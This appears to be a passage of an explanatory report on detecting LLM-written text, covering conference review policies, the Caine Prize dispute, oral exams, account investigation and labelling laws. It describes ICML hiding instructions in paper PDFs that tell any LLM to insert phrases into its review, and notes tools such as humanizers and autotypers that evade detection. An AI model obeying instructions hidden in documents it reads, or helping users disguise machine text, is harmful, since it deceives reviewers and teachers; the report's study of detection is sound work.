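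The organisers used Pangram's detector, which divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and reports the share of windows that it classifies as AI-generated. They shortened the windows to about 100 words so that a few AI-generated sentences would not cause a whole page to be classified that way. This cut the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. The organisers rejected papers that scored at least 90%. They also rejected papers that scored at least 80% if there was another reason for suspicion, such as a second rejected paper by one of the authors, and papers that scored at least 50% if the authors had not declared any AI use. If a paper scored between 80% and 90% with no other warning sign, its authors could appeal.

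As a control, the organisers ran the detector on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT. None scored 50% or more, so probably fewer than 2% of papers written without an LLM would score that high. It is less certain that the detector can tell permitted editing from forbidden rewriting. The organisers tested it on only ten passages that GPT-5.5 had edited in permitted ways. It flagged none, but it could still wrongly flag up to a quarter of passages with any one kind of permitted editing.

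An author who worked out every idea alone but let an LLM rewrite the whole paper would have broken the rule. The organisers argue that reviewers can't distinguish such a paper from one whose ideas came from the model, and that authors should be responsible for proving the difference. To appeal, authors had to produce a version history with the text before the AI edits, after them and as submitted. The burden of proof is on the accused here too, but these authors had agreed to a specific rule, while many accused students didn't know they needed to keep drafts.

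ICML had promised some authors that nobody would use an LLM to review their papers, and it checked for violations with hidden instructions rather than by judging style. Agarwal and colleagues report that the organisers chose two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any LLM to include both in its review. The chance of picking a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, and a person checked every match. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 0.0001.

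ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because a reviewer their authors had to provide in order to submit had broken the no-LLM rule. Any co-authors lost their paper too. The organisers deleted all 795 reviews that broke the rule and removed the 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews.

ICLR used detectors to pick out papers and reviews for senior organisers to check, but punished people only for concrete failings such as false claims or invented references. This policy protects someone who used an LLM honestly from a mistaken detector score, but it also lets through bland, machine-written reviews that are factually correct.

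### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026, The Atlantic alleged that generative AI might have written *The Blue Fighter*, the story that had won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. A score from Pangram's detector led to a review of the $13,000 award, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026).

The prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the story's first publisher, and had an independent investigator examine the metadata of his drafts. Four Word documents recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing, according to a statement in the Caine Prize's *Press* section. On November 11 the trustees announced that the review had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood.

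This was much better evidence than a detector's score because it concerned how that particular story was written. Pangram made no mistakes on novel excerpts in the Chicago test, but if people scan enough prize-winning stories, even a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 will eventually flag an innocent winner's story. *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that the case also raised questions about racial bias. The Chicago test can't settle those because its fiction came from old novels.

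For 2027, the prize bans AI-translated stories and AI-generated text, even if the writer has edited it. It also requires a writer's consent before anyone runs an entry through a detector. That rule binds the organisers, but outsiders can still scan any story once it is published.

### The case for keeping detectors

Defenders can point out that the newest detectors rarely flag long human-written texts by mistake. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 99% of the flags in the opening example would be correct. Many of the worst reported cases involve older tools or staff who ignored the instructions.

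They also argue, as some Washington State instructors did, that a flag is useful as a reason to look more closely. Suppose a lecturer compares each flagged essay with the student's in-class writing, and this raises doubts about 60% of cheats and 5% of honest students. In the example with 90 wrongful flags, 480 LLM-written essays and about five honest ones would be flagged and also raise doubts in the comparison, so 99% of the remaining suspicions would be correct. That figure would be 90% with the flag alone and 57% with the comparison alone. However, the comparison would wrongly clear 320 of the flagged cheats.

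These rates are invented, and the gain depends on the second check being independent of the first. It may not be, since a lecturer who has just seen a score of 100% may find it easier to notice odd changes in style. The five or so honest students who failed both checks would still have to explain themselves, which is a small matter in a friendly conversation but a serious one if the university withholds their results for six months.

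The argument from fairness, that students who write their own essays lose out if others get better marks with AI, is harder to answer. In the University of Reading's experiment, GPT-4's exam scripts scored about five points higher than real students' work, and markers missed nearly all of them. Jim Samuel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to be sure that someone used AI, but that it would be "very counterproductive" if students thought they could get top grades with it unpunished. Students can complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with AI, according to research published by England's Office for Students that Goldbach cites. A university that only switches off its detector has therefore done nothing for honest students. But a detector helps them only if it catches a good share of the cheats or deters them.

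### Does detection deter anyone?

There is little direct evidence. In HEPI's survey of British undergraduates, 42% said the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI. Many of them may have given up acceptable uses, such as asking for an explanation of a concept, while more determined cheats may have carried on.

The conferences show that clear rules and the threat of punishment don't stop everyone. ICML's trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say the trap was easy to get around, but it still caught hundreds of reviewers. Nobody knows how many others wrote their own reviews because they had heard about the trap, or just removed the hidden instruction before using an LLM.

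NeurIPS required position-paper authors to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. The share of position papers in which the detector flagged every window, at its default window length, still rose from 8.2% in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026. The share also rose in another NeurIPS track, from 0.4% to 2.1%, so the increase among position papers might have been larger without the rule. The 2027 conferences will be a better test because authors and reviewers now know that organisers are willing to reject hundreds of papers.

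Detection may also push people towards better concealment. *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) describes students using humanizers and autotypers, programs that type a finished text into a document as if someone were composing it. Autotypers are a particular problem for universities that ask for a version history instead of a detector score, because they make the history easier to fake. Honest students may also have no history to show if they wrote the essay in one sitting.

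### Deceptive content online

A student who submits an LLM's essay as their own misleads the teacher about who wrote it, so detecting LLM text can expose the deception. Online deception is usually about something else, such as whether a claim is true or whether a reviewer bought the product. The share of LLM text on a platform can therefore be a very poor guide to the amount of deception there.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a platform receives ten million comments a day. Fake accounts post 100,000 of them using an LLM, and honest users post a million that an LLM has translated or polished. The platform's detector catches 60% of LLM text and wrongly flags 0.5% of human text.

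| Kind of comment | Number a day | Flagged by this detector | Flagged by a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fake accounts, LLM-written | 100,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| From honest users, with LLM help | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Written without an LLM | 8,900,000 | 44,500 | 0 |
| Share of flags on fake accounts | | 8.5% | 9.1% |

A perfect detector is barely more useful than the mediocre one, because honest people write most of the flagged comments in either case. Moderators would need more than 11,000 hours a day to check the mediocre detector's 704,500 flags at one minute each. If the platform deleted flagged comments automatically, it would delete the comments of ten honest LLM users for every fake account's comment it removed.

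Honest use on this scale is plausible. Visokay and colleagues found the largest share of AI text among the least-connected websites, which include those of a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and a pizza restaurant. Business owners writing a page about their prices have good reason to use an LLM, and so do non-native speakers writing a comment.

A detector also misses deception that doesn't use an LLM. The fake International Burke Institute mostly copied other people's articles, which a detector would probably have classified as human-written. DCWeekly's operators were running a propaganda site before they started using an LLM.

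Comments are also short, and detectors can miss more LLM-generated text in short passages. The NeurIPS organisers ran Pangram's detector on ten papers that ChatGPT had written, checking the text in windows of different lengths. It flagged every window at the default length of 250 to 350 words, an average of 91% at about 100 words, and only 62% at about 50 words. Many comments and reviews are no longer than about 50 words. Platforms also can't usually check a result by asking for drafts, as a university can with a student, because few people keep drafts of a restaurant review.

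Combining many posts from one account gives a detector more text to analyze, but it still can't distinguish a propagandist from a person who uses an LLM to correct the English in every post. Online, detection works best when the publisher is lying about who wrote the text. Content farms that invent journalists do this, but even for these sites NewsGuard needs analysts to remove the detector's false positives.

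## Responses that do not depend on judging the text

If students write an essay under supervision, nobody has to work out afterwards whether an LLM wrote it. Supervised and oral assessments are the most reliable alternative to detection in education, although they take a lot of staff time and can't test everything a degree teaches. Nobody can supervise the people who post comments and articles online, but platforms can investigate how accounts behave, and the EU and China now require labels on some AI-generated text. People determined to deceive can often evade both measures.

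### What the English regulator expects

In summer 2026, England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, interviewed and held discussions with over 300 students and staff, together with Advance HE, an organisation that works to improve university teaching. *Making AI work for students* (Office for Students, November 2026) concludes that people can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without the knowledge the assessments are supposed to test, and that universities usually can't establish whether a student followed their AI policy.

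The participants came from at least 127 institutions, and 91 of the participants were students or student representatives (McVitty, 2026, *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*). Conversations like these are good evidence of the problems universities face, but not of how common those problems are. For example, some participants described classmates who finished assessments in minutes with AI and got marks similar to those of students who worked unaided. These accounts are second-hand, though the University of Reading's experiment with fake students makes them easy to believe.

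England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, now expects universities to use assessments that reliably show what students themselves know and can do. It thinks secure assessments, which prevent students from using AI, will often be the most effective. Universities may still set work that allows AI if the work tests the intended skills. The regulator published guidance because participants wanted to know how its existing rules apply to AI, according to its *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026). If a university breaks those rules, the regulator can fine it, attach conditions to its registration or suspend some of its public funding, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026).

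The Guardian summarised this as a call to return to traditional exams. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, objects that the regulator's report uses the word "traditional" only once and also supports innovative assessments that include AI. McVitty complains that most universities already know they have a problem but have little money to redesign their assessments and no roadmap for doing it.

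### Exams and oral questioning

An oral exam can secure work done at home by requiring the student to explain the essay or program in person, however much help they had with it. In *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, the most consistent objection to oral exams was that they don't scale to large classes. If each exam takes 20 minutes, plus ten for notes and marking, a course with 300 students needs 150 hours of examiner time, or about four weeks of full-time work.

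*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews earlier research on oral exams in computing and finds the same limit. It also finds that examiners are consistent only if they follow a script. Some courses with hundreds of students have managed by having teaching assistants conduct the exams, and students there found the exams less stressful after their first one.

An LLM can also conduct oral exams. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) had an AI system question 247 students about programs they had submitted for an operating systems course. The students sat 546 exams, and the models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average, or about $750 altogether. Nearly all of the submitted code passed the automated tests, so it had become almost useless for ranking students. Students' oral scores had no clear correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07) but correlated moderately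 with their average grade across the degree (0.42).

This suggests that the oral exam measured something that the code did not. Oral scores may partly reflect confidence in speaking as well as understanding of the code, and that confidence might also help students in the rest of their degree. The average grade is also an imperfect standard, because it may include coursework that students completed with AI. Still, the average of two oral scores predicted the average grade about as well as grades in three semester-long programming courses did.

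Students don't necessarily welcome an AI examiner. In a survey in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), 12 of 30 students found an AI oral exam much more stressful than a written one. Four wanted AI oral exams in future, while eight preferred a human examiner. Sarne and colleagues found that students were sceptical at first but rated the AI exam more favourably after taking it twice. An AI examiner also removes only part of the work, because somebody still has to make sure the student isn't reading answers from another chatbot.

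### Securing part of a degree

A university doesn't have to secure every assessment. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* describes two lanes. Lane 1 assessments are secure and in person, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. Lane 2 assessments are open, so students can use any tool, and teachers advise them on which uses will help them learn. In a science degree, for example, students might develop their laboratory and analytical skills through several open courses, then take an oral exam and a supervised skills test at the end of a research project.

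The University of Sydney rejects the common compromise of letting students use AI for ideas but not for writing, because it can't enforce that rule on work done at home. It planned to assume from January 2025 that students would use AI in open assessments, and its staff sorted existing assessments into the new categories that June. The University of Bath has a similar system, which *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) credits with making Bath's assessments more resilient. That is true almost by definition, because the system abolishes unsupervised assessments that prohibit AI.

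The open lane also removes much of the deception, because a student who submits LLM text where the rules allow it isn't misleading the teacher about anything the teacher had a right to assume. But the mark is then weaker evidence of what the student can do alone, so the secure assessments have to cover everything the university wants to certify.

How much assessment to secure depends mostly on staff time. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), guidance commissioned by Australia's higher education regulator, compares securing one task in every subject with securing assessments at a few points in a degree. Suppose a three-year degree has 24 subjects and each oral exam takes half an hour of staff time. One exam per subject would take 12 hours per student, while one at the end of each year would take an hour and a half. For 1,000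 students, the totals would be 12,000 and 1,500 hours.

Securing assessment in every subject is quicker to introduce because each teacher can do it alone, but it depends on dozens of teachers getting it right. Securing assessment across a whole degree requires teachers to plan together and may make it harder for students to choose their own subjects or change programmes. The whole-degree approach suits medicine better than a flexible arts degree, and Lodge and colleagues know of few successful examples in complex degrees. They also describe a mixture of the two approaches. Their guidance is based on consultation with experts, so it is better evidence of what these systems require than of how much cheating they prevent.

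### What supervised assessment loses

Igor Chirikov, who led the large American study of AI cheating, told Kapoor that exams in controlled settings "only cover a narrow group of skills". Research universities also want students to learn things that take weeks, such as revising an argument several times or struggling with a difficult program. A two-hour exam can test whether students know how to structure an essay, but not whether they can find sources, change their minds and rewrite the essay. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, calls a return to in-person assessment the worst thing universities could do, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026).

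These are good arguments against securing every assessment, but weaker arguments against securing some of them. If most students can get an LLM to write the long essay, its mark doesn't measure persistence either. An oral exam about a months-long project seems the best compromise, because the student still has to do extended work, or at least understand it well enough to answer questions.

Access is a harder problem. Lodge and colleagues warn that universities may fall back on timed exams because they are familiar, and that this could worsen inequalities. The regulator's study found that AI can particularly help disabled students and those whose first language isn't English, and these students may also be at a disadvantage in a timed exam or a fast conversation. Extra time and a choice of format would help but add to the cost. Students on fully online courses may not be able to travel to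 an exam.

Supervising those students remotely means watching them through a camera or controlling their computers, which is intrusive and still leaves ways to cheat. Lodge and colleagues warn about deepfakes in online assessments, and Sydney points out that manufacturers already build AI into glasses and hearing aids. An examiner might reasonably ask a student to take off smart glasses, but not a hearing aid.

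### Records of the writing process

Checking drafts and version histories takes less work. Programs such as Google Docs save earlier versions of a document, so a student can show how an essay developed, and a teacher can ask about a paragraph that appeared all at once. Drafts were the best evidence in the Caine Prize case, and NeurIPS required them from authors who appealed. But a paragraph can appear all at once because the student wrote it by hand first, and a student can create a gradual version history by typing out an LLM's answer from a phone.

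The value of a writing history depends on how many cheats can fake one. There is little evidence on how well teachers can tell a real history from a fake one, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose half of the students under suspicion cheated, and that 90% of the honest students but only 30% of the cheats can produce a convincing history. One in eight of the students who can't produce one would then be innocent. If autotypers, which are programs that imitate a person typing, enabled 80% of the cheats to produce one, one in three of the students without a convincing history would be innocent, and almost half of the students with one would have cheated.

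Records of the writing process are better as a defence than as a routine test. Weeks of messy drafts are strong evidence that a student did the work, but a missing history proves little unless the student knew in advance that they had to keep one. Requiring students to record every keystroke would also be a form of surveillance, and it would show how they typed the words but not where the ideas came from.

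### Investigating accounts

Platforms can look for accounts that act together, whatever their posts look like. They can see which accounts share a device or an internet address, were created on the same day, or keep commenting on the same posts. If two unrelated users each comment on 20 randomly chosen threads out of a forum's 1,000 in a month, they will share 0.4 threads on average, and the chance that they share eight or more is about six in ten billion.

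A million users form 500 billion pairs, and even if users chose threads at random, about 300 innocent pairs would share that many threads. Real users with a common interest, such as gas furnaces, turn up in the same discussions more often than chance would predict, so investigators need other evidence as well.

Investigation has the best record of any of these measures against deceptive text. OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed influence operations this way, and the journalist Jean-Marc Manach has traced networks of French AI news sites. Investigation also works on operators who copy their text or write it by hand. But it requires skilled people, outsiders seldom have the necessary data, and nobody can calculate how many operations it misses. Testing it on accounts that platforms have already caught would mostly measure how well it finds similar accounts.

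### Identity checks and posting limits

A regulator could count a comment only after its sender confirms it. In the California air-quality case, staff wrote to a sample of the senders, and hardly any replied. Requiring confirmation from the start would have let the agency exclude unconfirmed comments, but some of those could have come from genuine supporters who ignored the email. The requirement also would not stop an operator who controls the email addresses, because the operator can confirm every comment.

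Checking official identity documents would make false identities harder to create, but it excludes people without documents and endangers those who have good reason to stay anonymous. South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities from 2007 until 2012, when its Constitutional Court struck down the rule after finding no clear fall in illegal posts. The rule targeted abuse by real people, so it is only indirect evidence about fake ones. A less intrusive method would be a credential that proves an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing who that person is. None of these checks would stop someone from renting out a real identity or posting an LLM's comment under their own name.

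Posting limits force an operator to use more accounts. If each account can post 20 comments a day, posting 100,000 in a day takes at least 5,000 accounts, which are harder to create and easier to link to one another than a few would be. Limits do little against smaller operations. The Zurich researchers posted only about nine Reddit comments a day across all their accounts, so a limit of 20 per account would hardly have affected them.

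A forum's posting limit also can't stop content farms from publishing on their own sites. The operator of a recommendation feed could limit how many articles it shows from one owner, but would first have to find out which sites have the same owner. Limiting articles by owner could make a difference because a few hundred publishers are behind most of the sites on Manach's list. There is little direct evidence on how much identity checks or posting limits reduce deceptive LLM text.

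### Provenance records

Provenance records show where content came from. C2PA, the main open standard, attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file, listing what created it and any later edits. It was designed mainly for images, video and audio. A camera can sign a photograph when it is taken, but a keyboard can't verify that the person typing composed the text.

A newspaper could still digitally sign its articles, which would help readers recognise a fake site that imitates it. The signature would prove who published an article but not whether an LLM wrote it, and it would be lost when someone copied the words into an email or comment. A watermark survives copying because it is in the word choices, which is why researchers have tested watermarks on text much more thoroughly than signatures.

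### What the labelling laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places separate duties on the companies that provide AI systems and on those who use them professionally. China's labelling rules also cover platforms and ordinary users.

| Duty | Who must act | Text covered | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: a mark that software can detect | Companies that provide AI systems | Generated or altered text | Standard editing help; changes that don't substantially alter the user's text | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
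| EU: disclosure to readers | Professional users | Text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility | August 2, 2026 |
| China: visible and hidden labels | AI services, platforms and users | Text from public AI services, with visible labels where it could confuse people | A service can omit the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling | September 1, 2025 |

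The later EU date comes from the 2026 amendments to the Act, which gave existing systems four extra months to comply with the marking duty. Companies that break either EU rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some labelling laws don't cover text, such as California's AI Transparency Act, which covers only images, video and audio.

The EU exception for standard editing covers a writer who asks an LLM to correct commas, but it is unclear whether it covers heavier rewriting. The exception for reviewed text is more important because it allows a newspaper to publish an LLM's article about an election without telling readers, as long as an editor has checked it and the paper takes responsibility for it. Most of the undisclosed AI use that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers might therefore be legal in the EU, depending on how carefully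 editors reviewed it.

Content farms would find this exception harder to use. NewsGuard lists only sites that publish AI text without significant human oversight and don't clearly disclose it, which is close to what the EU rule forbids. A publisher could name an editor, but nobody could plausibly review thousands of articles a day. The rule applies only to matters of public interest, so it would cover a false story about carcinogenic meat but probably not a recipe.

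China's rules go further, with a visible label that can appear at the beginning, middle or end of a text and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell readers when they find one. If there isn't one but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the text as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other signs of AI, it labels the text as suspected AI-generated, which again risks wrongly flagging human writers. Copying the text into a comment box removes the metadata, so the hidden label works much better for files than for comments.

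### Why labels mostly bind the honest

Labelling laws work best on companies that regulators can identify, locate and penalise. The EU's marking duty formally covers free and open-source systems too, but regulators can't easily force an anonymous operator in another country to leave the mark on. China prohibits people from removing labels, but to enforce this it has to find the people who do it.

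The laws also don't cover many of the people who might mislead a reader. The EU's disclosure duty doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, and an essay handed to a teacher isn't published to inform the public, so a student who submits LLM text may break the university's rules without breaking the AI Act.

If honest users label their LLM-generated text and deceivers don't, a label can be a sign of honesty. In the earlier example of a platform that receives ten million comments a day, if 80% of the honest LLM comments and 5% of the fake ones carry a label, only 0.6% of labelled comments are fake, compared with 1.0% of unlabelled ones. Readers would be wrong to take a missing label as a sign that a comment is genuine. Even an accurate label may not make propaganda less persuasive.

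A law can also prohibit the lie, however it was written. The FTC has banned fake reviews in the United States since October 2024, including reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. The ban covers fake reviews written by hand, but not a real customer's review just because ChatGPT corrected the spelling. To enforce it, investigators need to find out whether the reviewer exists and bought the product, and a seller's order records are more useful for that than the wording of the review.
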